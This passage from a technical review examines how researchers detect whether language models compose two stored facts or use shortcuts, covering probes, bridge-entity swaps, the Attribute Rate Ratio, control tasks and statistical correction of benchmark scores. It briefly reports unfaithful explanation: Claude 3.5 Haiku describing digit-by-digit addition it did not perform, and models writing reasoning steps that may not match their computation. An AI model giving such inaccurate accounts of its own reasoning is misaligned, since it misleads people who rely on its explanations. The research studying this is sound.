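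The closest match between reading and use comes from Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*. They studied a small model that passes its hidden states through the same four layers six times, a design known as a looped transformer. On chains of ten invented facts stored in its weights, they trained probes to find the directions that distinguish one entity from another. They then replaced only the part of a hidden state that lies along those directions:

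h′ = h + P(h_donor − h)

h_donor is the state at the same token in another question, and P projects onto the probe's directions. Replacements during the second to fifth passes changed the final answer to the one implied by the donor's entity in 79–97% of cases. Replacing the same number of random directions, matched in size, did so 67 to 82 percentage points less often. When the donor question reached the same entity through a different relation, the model kept its original answer more than 99.5% of the time.

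The model therefore used the directions the probe found. Even so, the swap missed up to 21% of cases, even though the model almost certainly composes facts. It couldn't have memorized enough ten-hop chains to explain its results. The miss rate could be higher on ordinary questions, because Massoli and colleagues kept only pairs of questions in which the probes had identified the entities with high confidence. They also found that earlier entities in a chain stayed readable after later ones appeared, so a readable entity may be one the model no longer uses.

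### Whether the first hop's result fits the second

A model can represent e2 and have learned the second fact, yet still fail to combine them. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* attributes this to how the upper layers learn single facts. When a model learns "John Lennon's spouse was Yoko Ono" as a single fact, the lower layers can work out Ono from the words, and the upper layers need only convert the result into an output. But a two-hop question requires the upper layers to apply "spouse" to Lennon when only a hidden state represents him.

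To test this, the researchers used almost the same invented world as Ye and colleagues and fitted a linear map from the state after layer 5 to the final state. The fit was nearly perfect for single facts and clearly worse for two-hop questions, as expected if the upper layers did more of the computation for those questions. They then trained only the upper layers further on isolated facts, with hidden states instead of tokens as input. Accuracy rose substantially on the combinations the model had failed on, although this training included no two-hop questions.

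*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* found a more basic mismatch, between e2 as an output and e2 as an input, in models trained only on single facts. When the researchers replaced e2 in the single-fact prompt (e2, r2) with the state produced by (e1, r1), the model completely failed to produce e3 for chains it hadn't trained on. Nothing in training had required it to treat the two forms of e2 as the same. Adding trivial training examples in which the model repeated e2, which the paper calls an identity bridge, let it answer some withheld questions.

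Looping solves the problem because the same layers handle both hops. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* compared the model's vectors for e2 as an intermediate result and e2 as an input, using cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones). Similarity was about 0 in the standard model and 0.81 in the looped one. The looped model correctly answered 97% of questions with an isolated second fact and 84% of those with two isolated facts, which the standard model failed.

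These results suggest checking the form of e2, as well as its presence, when labelling questions. Ye and colleagues found that as the states for one entity became more similar across questions during training, accuracy on withheld questions rose. In a larger model with 1.5 billion parameters, however, this similarity no longer closely tracked accuracy on combinations of practised facts. Ye and colleagues conclude that a consistent form is necessary but not sufficient, since the model must also learn the second hop.

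### A direct link that passes the withheld test

The simplest model in the identity-bridge paper answered withheld two-hop questions after training only on single facts and the repeat-e2 examples. It has one layer and assigns each token a row of scores, one for every possible answer. To answer a question, it adds the rows for e1, r1 and r2 and picks the answer with the highest total. It has no step at which it could find e2 and then look something up from it, so it is a counterexample to Ye and colleagues' assumption that any correct solution passes through e2, at least implicitly.

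Training favours scores with a simple shared structure. The row for e2 has to give high scores to e2 and e3, and the row for e1 has to give a high score to e2. The simplest set of rows that does this also raises e3's score in the row for e1. So the model learns a direct link from e1 to e3, although no training example contained both. The paper proves this for the simplest case and shows that an ordinary GPT-2 model developed a similar pattern of scores.

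Withholding combinations therefore rules out memorised answers but not direct links of this kind. Such links help less when each head entity has more two-hop answers. In the simplest case each had only one, so a link from e1 alone was enough. As the researchers raised the number to nine, accuracy fell in both the one-layer model and GPT-2. In Ye and colleagues' invented world, each entity led to up to 400 two-hop answers, so a link from e1 alone would rarely pick the right one. Together with the successful swaps, this makes composition the likely route for their model's answers to withheld questions.

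### Invented facts in pretrained models

Balesni and colleagues wrote 693 chains of invented facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They used them to fine-tune four models already trained on ordinary text: Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. The training data included the two-hop question for 450 chains, but only the single facts for the other 243. The models learned the facts in those 243 chains and combined them well when they could write out the steps, but did no better than chance when they could not.

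Like the small models, Llama failed on combinations of two isolated facts. The researchers tried to help it by storing first-hop facts in its lower layers and second-hop facts in the layers above, and by rewarding it for making e2 readable after an early layer. Neither method worked. The reward made e2 readable on training questions but not on new ones.

The result was different when questions combined one invented fact with one real fact. For example, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B that the favourite programming language of an invented person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, was Scala, then asked about Scala's creator or release year without naming the language. Llama recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions without written steps. If recall of the two facts was independent, it could recall both for about 64%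 of the questions and combined them on about 31% of those.

Balesni and colleagues leave open why a real second fact makes the difference. Results from the small models suggest that a model can use a fact as a second hop only if it did so in training. Ordinary text could provide that training for Scala, since writers often refer to a language without naming it and then discuss its creator. If so, models should fail when the first fact is real and the second is invented, but the experiment didn't test this.

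The 20% shows that Llama combined facts it had learned separately, since no text could have linked an invented person to Scala's creator, Martin Odersky. The researchers call this definitive evidence of latent two-hop reasoning, but it doesn't show when Llama combined the facts. Fine-tuning that linked Nadia to Scala could also have linked her to Odersky, as happened in the one-layer model. Llama could then answer without recalling Scala when asked the question.

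The identity-bridge paper reports some evidence for this in pretrained models fine-tuned on single facts from TwoHopFact. When a model began to get a two-hop question right, the answer usually also became more probable after a shortened prompt without the first relation, such as one asking in which city a novel was born. As with the prompt "The spouse of Imagine is", this evidence is ambiguous because a model may fill in the missing person and compose after all.

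Training on invented facts can also create a shortcut. When Balesni and colleagues put both invented facts in the same training document, accuracy rose above chance, but they point out that the model could then learn to predict the answer (e3) directly from the first entity (e1). They warn that this research can produce spurious successes, through memorisation and shortcuts, and spurious failures, through artificial set-ups unlike the training of leading models. Their own result with two invented facts might be a spurious failure, since it would wrongly suggest that language models can't compose facts at all.

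### What carries over to large models

A small model can hold a readable bridge without using it, so a readable bridge alone doesn't prove use in larger models either. The 92% false alarm rate may not carry over to pretrained models, because it comes from a model that learned each fact in exactly the form in which it appeared in the two-hop question, with one token per entity. A pretrained model is trained on facts in many wordings and may store some of them in several places. Its bridge entities are also much harder to decode, as the misses on right answers showed.

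Even in small models, composition depends on the training mix. Ye and colleagues found that their model reached phase III when 80% of the facts were practised but not when 50% were. They used 7.2 two-hop questions for every practised fact and think that ratio is plausible for real text. Balesni and colleagues say it is unclear whether pretraining data has enough two-hop examples.

Some of these results also appear in larger experiments. Yao and colleagues found the same steep growth in data needs in GPT-2 models with up to 770 million parameters and in one pretrained on ordinary text. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports similar gains from looping with a Llama-style design and with natural-language questions based on Wikidata, although accuracy with two isolated facts was only 54–66%. These models are still very small by 2026 standards, and Massoli and colleagues say that synthetic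 tasks don't establish whether their findings extend to models trained on natural text.

### Testing a probe on known routes in a large model

None of these studies checked a probe's classifications of individual questions against known routes in a large pretrained model. Researchers could build such a test from existing pieces, starting with questions like the one about Nadia, where the model can't have memorised the answer. They could give each invented person many facts, so that no single answer is tied to that person and a direct link is an unlikely explanation. The questions the model answers correctly would serve as the composed examples.

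They would also need shortcuts where the bridge can still be decoded, because decoding was misleading in those cases in the small model. One way is to teach a two-hop answer that contradicts the single facts. The model learns that another invented person's favourite language is Scala, but also learns to answer "Guido van Rossum" when asked who created that person's favourite language. If it gives that answer, it must be using the taught answer, since composing the facts would give Odersky. Testing the single fact afterwards would confirm that the model still links the person to Scala and hasn't switched to Python, which van Rossum created.

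The probe would then label every item without being told its group. Its sensitivity is the share of composed items it labels composed, and its specificity is the share of shortcut items it labels shortcut. Balesni and colleagues had 63 types of question and about 20 invented people for each, or roughly 1,260 questions. At 20% accuracy, that gives about 250 right answers. If the probe labeled 80% of those composed, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points, assuming the questions are independent. Some right answers would be lucky guesses, which would make the probe look worse than it is.

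A probe that scores well on invented facts taught by fine-tuning might still be less accurate on facts like Lennon's marriage to Ono, which models learn from many texts over a long training run. Fine-tuning may store a fact in different layers or in a form that is easier for the probe to read. Researchers could estimate this effect by teaching one group of invented facts during pretraining and another by fine-tuning, then comparing the probe's error rates on the two.

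## Sorting individual questions by internal signal, and how often the sorting is right

A few studies have sorted questions about real people and places by whether the model composed facts or used a shortcut. Nobody knows which route the model took on such questions, so the researchers had to make their own reference labels or do without any. The most direct attempt is *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs* by Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025; a different Yang from the one behind TwoHopFact). Their method, the Attribute Rate Ratio, classifies each question, and they report about 90% accuracy on eight models.

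### The Attribute Rate Ratio

The method reads the head entity's last token, for example "Picchu" in "The primary language spoken in the country where Machu Picchu is located is". To check that this was the right place to read, the researchers blocked the prompt's last token from drawing on the head entity. Doing this in the middle-to-upper layers cut the answer's probability by up to 40–50%, whether the question was classed as composed or as a shortcut.

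The procedure for one question has five steps:

1. Take the hidden state at the last token of e1 after each layer.
2. Apply the logit lens and keep the 1,000 most probable tokens.
3. Make one word list for e2 (Peru) and one for e3 (Spanish) by retrieving Wikipedia paragraphs about each, splitting them into tokens and dropping common words and word fragments.
4. Calculate the share of the 1,000 tokens that appear in each list. This share is the entity's attribute rate, AR.
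5. Compute ARR = log(AR(e2) ÷ AR(e3)) over a window of consecutive layers around the point where the rates level off. A value above zero means composed, and zero or below means shortcut.

In LLaMA 2 7B, the average rates for composed questions were 58% for the bridge entity and 38% for the answer, a natural-log ratio of about 0.4. For shortcut questions they were 5% and 35%, a log ratio of about −1.9. The answer's rate hardly differed between the two groups, so the difference in the ratio comes almost entirely from the bridge entity's rate.

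Counting related words can detect a bridge entity even when its name takes several tokens and is hard to find with the logit lens. For example, "temple" or "Perú" can count as evidence of Peru. The method needs no training and took about 7 seconds per 100 questions on LLaMA 2 7B, compared with an hour or two for a single attribution graph.

The method requires e2 and e3 to be specified in advance. Benchmarks usually list them, but the list may not match what the model does. If a model got from Machu Picchu to Spanish through "the Andes" instead of Peru, the method would probably classify the answer as a shortcut. The threshold of zero is also somewhat arbitrary, because the attribute rate does not adjust for the length of the word lists. An entity with more Wikipedia text has a longer list and so a higher rate, whatever the model is doing.

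### What the 90% refers to

Yang, Sun and colleagues scored the method separately on the questions they had labelled as shortcuts and those they had labelled as composed. The last column gives the share of each model's questions that received neither label.

| Model | Questions | Shortcut items, share right | Composed items, share right | No label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 4,728 | 1,878, 90.31% | 328, 87.78% | 53% |
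| LLaMA 2 13B | 5,530 | 2,246, 91.23% | 543, 88.33% | 50% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,342 | 574, 89.39% | 87, 85.79% | 51% |
| Pythia 12B | 1,809 | 686, 90.01% | 102, 86.56% | 56% |
| DeepSeek 1.3B | 2,357 | 1,104, 90.21% | 213, 86.71% | 44% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 4,311 | 1,725, 91.11% | 357, 87.92% | 52% |
| DeepSeek 14B | 4,928 | 1,758, 91.45% | 462, 88.33% | 55% |
| DeepSeek 32B | 5,455 | 1,930, 92.10% | 523, 89.02% | 55% |

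For LLaMA 2 7B, the method's sensitivity is therefore about 88% and its specificity about 90%. Both figures matter because shortcuts greatly outnumber composed answers. A method that called every answer a shortcut would be right on 85% of the 2,206 labelled questions, close to the ratio's 90%, but its sensitivity would be zero.

Some of the percentages can't come from a single pass over the items. For Pythia 6.9B, 85.79% of 87 composed items is 74.6 items. The figures may be averages over several runs or windows, but the researchers don't explain how they calculated them. They also give no rule for choosing the window, which ranges from four to seven layers depending on the model, and don't mention choosing it on separate questions. If they tuned the window on the questions they scored, the accuracies are somewhat too high.

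The 53% of questions without a label are a bigger problem. No shortcut test fired on them, but they failed one of the checks for composition. They are probably harder to classify than the rest, since the clear cases already have labels. If the method did no better than a coin toss on them, it would be right on 69% of LLaMA 2 7B's 4,728 questions, even if every reference label were correct.

### Where the reference labels come from

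The reference labels come from tests on the model's answers, so the 90% measures agreement with those tests. Yang, Sun and colleagues counted an answer as a shortcut for any of three reasons. In LLaMA 2 7B, 132 answers changed or became wrong when the researchers replaced words in the question with synonyms, which they took as a sign that the model had memorised the exact prompt. Another 728 answers stayed right when they hid the head entity in the prompt, and 1,018 stayed right when they hid the relation.

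More than half of the shortcut labels therefore rest on the test that hides the relation. A model can fail this test even when it composes the facts, as with "The spouse of Imagine is". The 132 are doubtful too, because a model may compose on one wording and fail on another.

To count as composed, a question had to pass all three shortcut tests, the model had to get both single facts right, and its written reasoning had to go through e2. Written reasoning is weak evidence about what happens when the model answers immediately. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) recounts a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly through features that worked like a lookup table. When asked how, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. Likewise, a model can include Peru in its written steps and still have a direct link from Machu Picchu to Spanish. Yang, Sun and colleagues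 acknowledge that written steps may not match the internal process.

The two groups also differ because only the composed questions had to pass a check that the model could recall both single facts. Some of the shortcut questions must be ones where the model can't recall e2, so its hidden state would contain few words about e2. The ratio could score well on these questions just by detecting whether the model can recall the first fact.

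Shortcuts are harder to detect when the model knows the bridge entity. In Ye and colleagues' small model, the logit lens found the bridge entity (e2) on 92% of the memorised answers. A fair test of the ratio would apply the same knowledge check to both groups and then see whether the bridge's rate still separates them. If specificity fell well below 90%, part of the published figure would reflect knowledge of the first fact.

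### Two checks and a doubtful application

Yang, Sun and colleagues tried to validate the ratio without reference labels by making two changes that should alter it. They first replaced the subject of a question, for example the Eiffel Tower with Big Ben. In LLaMA 2 7B's composed questions, the bridge's rate fell from 58% to 15%, presumably because they still used the original bridge's word list. The rate evidently depends on which entity the question names, which supports the claim that the hidden state contains the bridge, but not the claim that the model uses it.

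The match rates after the replacement serve as a baseline, because the question no longer concerned the original bridge entity. Tokens still matched that entity's word list at a rate of 15% for composed questions and 4% for shortcut questions. The composed group's lists evidently matched more tokens to begin with, perhaps because they were longer, which favours a "composed" verdict. But list length can't explain the whole difference, because the match rate before the replacement was almost four times the baseline for composed questions (58% against 15%) and barely above it for shortcut questions (5% against 4%).

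In the other check, they fine-tuned the models on text that paired the head entity with the answer, such as the question about the Eiffel Tower followed by "Paris is the capital city." This should encourage shortcuts. In LLaMA 2 7B, the bridge's rate on composed questions fell from 58% to 27%, while the answer's rate stayed at about 37%, so the average question's score went from positive to negative. The result in LLaMA 2 13B was similar.

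This is the better check, because it pushes the model in a known direction. The researchers don't report how many individual questions changed label, or confirm by another method that the model had stopped composing. In two examples they give, the ratio fell from 0.75 to 0.42 after a change of subject and from 0.65 to 0.20 after fine-tuning. Both final ratios are above zero, so the label would have stayed "composed".

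They also reduced the scores of bridge-related words in the hidden state and converted the edited scores back into a hidden state. The right answer became less probable, as expected if the model uses those words. But they don't report the same edit on shortcut questions, only on composed ones, so the drop could be due to general damage from the edit.

Finally, they applied the ratio to questions with an added statement that either misled the model or corrected it. This test is weak evidence. They define one category as right answers that survive a misleading statement and another as right answers that don't, but swap the two when they interpret the results. For LLaMA 2 13B, the shares above and below zero in one category are 72% and 38%, which add up to 110%. These questions also have no reference labels, so the test could not measure accuracy. They acknowledge in their limitations that they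 verified the ratio only indirectly and without much rigour.

### Labels from the activity of neurons

*Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024), an earlier attempt, sorted questions by the activity of particular neurons instead of the words in a hidden state. It is based on the idea that each fact depends on a small set of neurons. For each fact, the researchers used more than five wordings of the question to identify the neurons that contributed most to the right answer. They then compared the average activity of these neurons during the single question and the two-hop question. If the activity during the two-hop question fell well below a threshold, they counted the fact as not recalled.

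An answer counted as composed if the model recalled both facts and as a shortcut otherwise. When the models answered without written steps, the method classed 56% of Mistral 7B's right answers as composed, 61% of LLaMA 2 7B's and 72% of LLaMA 3 8B's. In most of the shortcuts, the model recalled only the second fact. This would fit with the model guessing the answer from words such as "chairperson" without working out which company the question means.

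These researchers report no accuracy because they had no reference labels, but another of their results allows a rough check. When the prompt included examples of written reasoning, the method classed 89–98% of right answers as composed. The model writes out both facts in that setting, so the remaining 2–11% may be composed answers that the method misses. It could miss more when the model doesn't write out its steps, because the name of e2 then doesn't appear in the text to help activate the neurons.

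The second result casts some doubt on the sorting. Silencing the first fact's neurons turned only 32–38% of right answers into wrong ones, although the method had classed 56–72% as using both facts. If those answers had depended on the first fact, silencing its neurons should have made more of them wrong. Other neurons may have taken over, or the selected neurons may not include everything that stores the fact. But the method may also count a fact as used when its neurons are active but the answer doesn't depend on them.

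The 61% for LLaMA 2 7B isn't directly comparable with the Attribute Rate Ratio study, in which 328 of 2,206 labelled questions (15%) counted as composed. The questions differ, and half of those in the ratio study have no label. If LLaMA 2 7B had composed on every unlabelled question, the share in that study would also be about 60%. This is unlikely, since some of those questions lack a label because the model didn't know one of the facts.

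*Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models* (2024) uses a related signal, the overlap between the neurons that matter for a multi-hop question and those that matter for its single-hop questions. High overlap suggests that the model works through the same facts. Overlap varies by degree, which suits answers that come from composition and a shortcut at once, but the measure needs a reference point for how much overlap counts as composition.

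### Comparing written reasoning with a probe

*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the reasoning a model writes down matches what it computes. To do this, it labels each question in TwoHopFact twice, once from the written reasoning and once from the hidden states using linear probes, for three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters.

The probe was trained on single-fact questions, such as "The spouse of Hailey Bieber is", to predict the first token of the answer from the hidden state at the last token of the subject. It was then applied to two-hop questions, such as who the mother of Hailey Bieber's spouse is, at the subject's last token in the question and at the same token in the first step of the model's written reasoning. The internal label was 1 if the probe predicted the bridge entity, Justin Bieber, at either place, and 0 otherwise. The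 written label was 1 if the reasoning named the bridge entity at the end of the first step and the start of the second.

The table shows the share of questions with each combination of labels.

| Model | Probe and text | Probe only | Text only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.2% | 17.5% | 32.0% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11.1% | 0.1% | 42.9% | 45.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.4% | 0.0% | 54.3% | 29.3% |

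If the text named a different entity as the bridge, Hong and colleagues also ran the probe on that entity. In the table, they counted the question under "Neither" if the probe found that entity and under "Text only" if it didn't. The table includes both right and wrong answers, and the models answered only 20–33% of the questions correctly.

Hong and colleagues suggest that the "Text only" questions, the most common kind of mismatch in all three models, show models reaching the answer by a shortcut while claiming to reason step by step. This inference is weak, because a model that writes "The spouse of Hailey Bieber is Justin Bieber" must have worked out the name by the time it writes "Justin". If the probe didn't find the name a token or two earlier, it most likely looked at the wrong token or layer, or couldn't read the form the model stored the name in. The probe's failure could be evidence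 of a shortcut only if the model would have given the same final answer without the name it had just written.

The opposite error is also possible. When asked which stock exchange lists the developer of the game *Plane Crazy*, Llama named the wrong developer, PopCap Games, in its text and answered NASDAQ. The probe found the right developer, InnerWorkings, so the question counted as using the bridge internally. But many technology companies are listed on NASDAQ, so the model could have given that answer for almost any of them.

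These labels describe a model that is writing out its steps, and only the reading at the subject token in the question also applies to a model that answers immediately. Hong and colleagues combined the two readings, so their results don't show how often the bridge entity could be identified from the subject-token reading alone.

They also tested whether the bridge affected the output. After training the models to make their text match the probe, they looked at questions on which the two had come to agree. In Qwen3 8B, most of these were questions where the probe found no bridge before or after training. Averaged over the models, replacing the bridge entity's hidden state with one from another question changed the output on 61% of the questions in this group before training and 65% after. If a label of 0 meant that the model didn't use the bridge, the replacement should seldom have changed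 the output. The test was crude, though, because it counted any change in the output, and the researchers don't report a comparison with an unrelated state. Either the probe misses many bridges that the model uses, or the edit disrupts answers that don't depend on the bridge.

### Agreement between two instruments

Hong and colleagues also used the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens that learns a correction for each layer. They counted the bridge as present if its first token was among the 100 most probable at any layer in either of the same two places. The probe and the tuned lens gave the same label to 85.8% of questions in Llama, 92.3% in Qwen3 and 90.2% in Gemma.

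As the researchers point out, most of this agreement comes from questions that both instruments labelled 0. The probe gave only 11–21% of questions a 1, and two instruments that each gave a 1 to a random 11% of questions would agree on 80% of them. The researchers don't report how many questions the tuned lens labelled 1. If it matched the probe's 11% in Qwen3, the tuned lens agreed with about two thirds of the probe's 1 labels, which is well above chance but leaves about a third unsupported.

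Disagreement sets a lower limit on error. When two instruments give different answers to the same yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong. So if they disagree on a share d of questions:

average error rate of the two ≥ d ÷ 2

The probe and the tuned lens disagree on 7.7% to 14.2% of questions, so their average error rate in identifying the bridge must be at least about 4% to 7%. Their agreement on the other questions doesn't put an upper limit on that rate, because both can miss the same bridge. They probably often do, since they read the same tokens and look for the same first token of a name.

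Agreement between methods would be more informative if they fail for different reasons, as a probe and a bridge swap do. A swap can fail because the edit was too weak, and a probe because it can't read the state, so a question that passes both is unlikely to have passed by accident. None of these studies ran another's method on its own questions, so the Attribute Rate Ratio, the neuron scores and the probes have never been used to label the same questions for the same model. Comparing them this way would require no invented facts and fairly little compute.

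### Rewording, layers and retraining

A label that changes when an irrelevant detail changes is unreliable. The simplest detail to vary is the wording. Asking for "the wife of the singer of Imagine" instead of "the spouse of the performer of Imagine" doesn't change the facts, so the label should usually stay the same. As with two instruments, if 10% of labels flipped between two wordings, at least 5% would be wrong, provided the model took the same route both times.

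A label that changes when a question is reworded may still be correct, because a model can have a memorised link that one phrasing triggers and another doesn't. Repeating a bridge swap on both wordings would help to distinguish this from a labelling error.

None of these studies reports how often labels flip when the wording changes. Yavuz comes closest. He found that the neurons that could move an answer to the bridge kept nearly the same ranking across wordings, but he studied at most 11 questions per model, and ranking neurons does not label a question. Yang, Sun and colleagues reworded their questions, but only to check which answers changed.

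The choice of layer can also change a question's label. *Layer-Order Inversion* found that in Llama 3 8B the bridge first became readable around layer 5 at the subject's last token and around layer 12 at the question's last token. Hong and colleagues instead read the subject token at the layer where the probe worked best on validation questions, which was layer 16 in Llama 3.1 8B, 18 in Qwen3 8B and 22 in Gemma 2 9B. They searched only the middle third of each model's layers, so they couldn't have picked a layer as early as 5.

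Yang, Sun and colleagues show how much the choice of layer can matter with a three-hop question, which asks for the capital of the country where the scientist who discovered radium was born. For the step to Marie Curie, the score was −0.09 at layer 50, +0.03 at layer 55 and +0.14 at layer 65, so the verdict changed from shortcut to composed within five layers. These values are differences between two scores, not logarithms of a ratio as in the two-hop method, so the example only suggests how that method behaves. The researchers don't report how many two-hop labels would change if the window moved by a layer or two.

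Probes also vary with the examples used to train them. Hong and colleagues reduced this problem in their multiplication task by averaging ten probes trained on resampled data, but they don't report how often the ten disagreed about a single question. For a different task, they trained a probe on ordinary outputs to detect whether a hint had influenced Qwen3 8B's answer. It scored 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but only 0.775 on outputs that came after a long reasoning trace. Retraining on such outputs raised the score to 0.894 and moved the best layer from 16 to 22. Their probe for two-hop questions might lose accuracy in the same way, because they trained it on single facts and then applied it to two-hop questions.

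The probes were 0.83 to 0.91 accurate on held-out examples across the three tasks, but that doesn't show whether they can tell a composed answer from a shortcut. In the two-hop task, the probe was trained to predict the first token of an entity's name, so high accuracy shows only that it can identify an entity from a hidden state.

### Control tasks

A probe may also do well by learning the task itself, without relying on anything the hidden state represents about it. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the word vectors of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each word a random part of speech and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, a probe can succeed only by memorising the label for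 each word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the neural network could memorise random labels almost as well as it learned the real ones. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence that ELMo's vectors represent parts of speech. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0).

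Control tasks remain a standard check, described in surveys such as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), but they aren't conclusive. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that other tests had shown to be selective still reached 74% on random labels. The researchers attributed the contradiction to control tasks' assumption that the vectors can't encode random labels. A vector that identifies its word gives a probe most of what it needs to look up a random label, so a high control score may partly reflect the vectors.

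For a two-hop question, the equivalent control would assign each head entity a random bridge of the right type, for example a random singer for each song. A probe that could learn these random pairs might also have memorised real ones, in which case it would output the right singer whether or not the model had recalled him. Hong and colleagues report no control task for their two-hop probe. They checked that their probes beat guessing the most common label, which is a much weaker test.

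A control for item labels should also account for question type. In SOCRATES, GPT-4o did far better on questions with a country as the bridge than on those with a year. A probe could therefore label most questions correctly just by recognising whether the bridge is a country or a year, without detecting anything specific to the individual question.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a chain of written reasoning will lead to the right answer when copied elsewhere. States from earlier in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by learning only where a state came from. To test for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states from the same place. All 50 probes did better than their controls, by an average of 0.28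 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, measured by AUROC (the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure).

The same design would suit two-hop questions. Researchers could shuffle the labels "composed" and "shortcut" among questions with the same two relations, such as the birthplace of a film's director, and retrain the probe. If the probe trained on the real labels did no better than the one trained on shuffled labels, it would be sorting types of question. The Attribute Rate Ratio isn't trained, so it can't memorise labels, but it could still separate question types rather than individual questions. Yang, Sun and colleagues report a fairly similar mix of bridge types in their composed and shortcut groups, so type alone can't account for 90% agreement. They don't break the accuracy down by relation, which would show whether the ratio can tell a composed answer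 from a shortcut when two questions have the same form.

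## Correcting a benchmark score with item labels

A method that mislabels one question in ten can't establish how a model answered the question about Lennon, but it may help to correct a benchmark score, because a score is an average. If researchers know how often the labels are wrong in each direction, they can estimate the total effect of the errors and remove it.

### Accuracy by composition

The quantity to estimate is accuracy by composition, the share of questions that a model answers correctly by composing the two facts. For N questions:

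accuracy by composition = (1/N) Σ cᵢ · P(composed | sᵢ)

Here cᵢ is 1 if the model answered question i correctly and 0 if it didn't, and sᵢ is the internal signal for that question, such as its Attribute Rate Ratio. Wrong answers add nothing to the sum, so only right answers need labels. If two models each get 60 of 100 questions right, but one composed facts on 55 of those and the other on 35, their accuracies by composition are 55% and 35%.

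If the label is a share instead of a probability, a question where composition and a memorised link contributed equally to the answer counts as half a success.

### Which questions to count

Suppose a model knows both single facts for 100 questions, answers 60 of them correctly, and composed on 20 of those according to labels that we trust for now. There are at least three ways to score it:

| Treatment of the 40 shortcut successes | Calculation | Score |
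|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes (the raw score) | 60 ÷ 100 | 60% |
| Count them as failures | 20 ÷ 100 | 20% |
| Leave them out of both counts | 20 ÷ 60 | 33% |

The 20% measures how often the model answered correctly by composing facts, but researchers often want to know how often it could have done so. The model might have composed the answer to any of the 40 shortcut questions if the shortcut hadn't existed. Its ability is 20% if it could have done this for none of them and 60% if it could have done it for all of them. Without further assumptions, the labels can't narrow this range.

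The 33% assumes that the model composes equally often on questions with and without a shortcut. Under that assumption, whether to leave out flagged questions depends on what the labels detect. Suppose that 40 of the 100 questions have a shortcut and that the model composes on a third of each group, which is 20 of the 60 without a shortcut and about 13 of the 40 with one. A filter based on the model's answers flags all 40, including the 13 on which the model composes. Leaving out the 40 gives the correct rate, 20 ÷ 60, or 33%. A perfect internal method would instead label 33 questions as composed and 27 as shortcuts. Leaving out the 27 would give 33 ÷ 73, or 45%, which is too high. Dividing by all 100 gives the correct 33%.

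The assumption is doubtful because shortcuts tend to exist for famous entities, whose facts may be easier to compose. If so, the model's true ability would be above 33%.

*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* left guessable successes out of both counts. GPT-4o composed successfully on 438 questions of the SOCRATES dataset and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 434, yet Claude had the higher latent composability, 8.4% against 7.6%. The percentages imply that fewer questions counted for Claude, about 5,200 against about 5,800 for GPT-4o. Because such differences can affect comparisons, the paper compared models of different sizes using only questions where every model knew both facts and none had a guessable answer.

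### How label errors change the share

The results Yang, Sun and colleagues published for the Attribute Rate Ratio show the effect of label errors. On LLaMA 2 7B, the ratio detected composition with a sensitivity of 87.78% and a specificity of 90.31%. If we accept their reference labels, the model composed facts on 328 questions and used a shortcut on 1,878, so the true composed share is 14.9%. The ratio labelled about 288 of the composed questions and 182 of the shortcuts as composed. Those 470 questions are 21.3% of the 2,206 total, about 1.4 times the true share.

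Only 288 of the 470 were really composed, so the positive predictive value, the probability that a question labelled composed was in fact composed, is 61%. A method that is right about 90% of the time on each group is wrong on nearly two in five of its "composed" labels, because there are so many more shortcuts to mislabel. The value changes with the mix of questions even if the method's error rates stay the same:

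| True composed share | Share labelled composed | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.6% | 32% |
| 14.9% | 21.3% | 61% |
| 50% | 48.7% | 90% |

A "composed" label from the same method is therefore much weaker evidence on a benchmark full of famous entities than on one built to resist shortcuts.

The share of items labelled composed can be too high or too low. It is too high whenever the true share is below (1 − specificity) ÷ (2 − specificity − sensitivity). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives this threshold for language models that grade other models' answers, but the same mathematics applies to any yes-or-no label. For LLaMA 2 7B the threshold is 44%, so uncorrected labels would overstate composition on most realistic benchmarks.

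### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The share labelled composed has two sources, composed questions with correct labels and shortcuts with wrong ones:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

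true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For LLaMA 2 7B, the corrected score is (0.213 + 0.903 − 1) ÷ (0.878 + 0.903 − 1) = 0.149, which matches the true share. The match is exact because the error rates come from the same questions, so it only confirms the algebra. On a new benchmark, the correction's accuracy depends on whether the error rates still hold.

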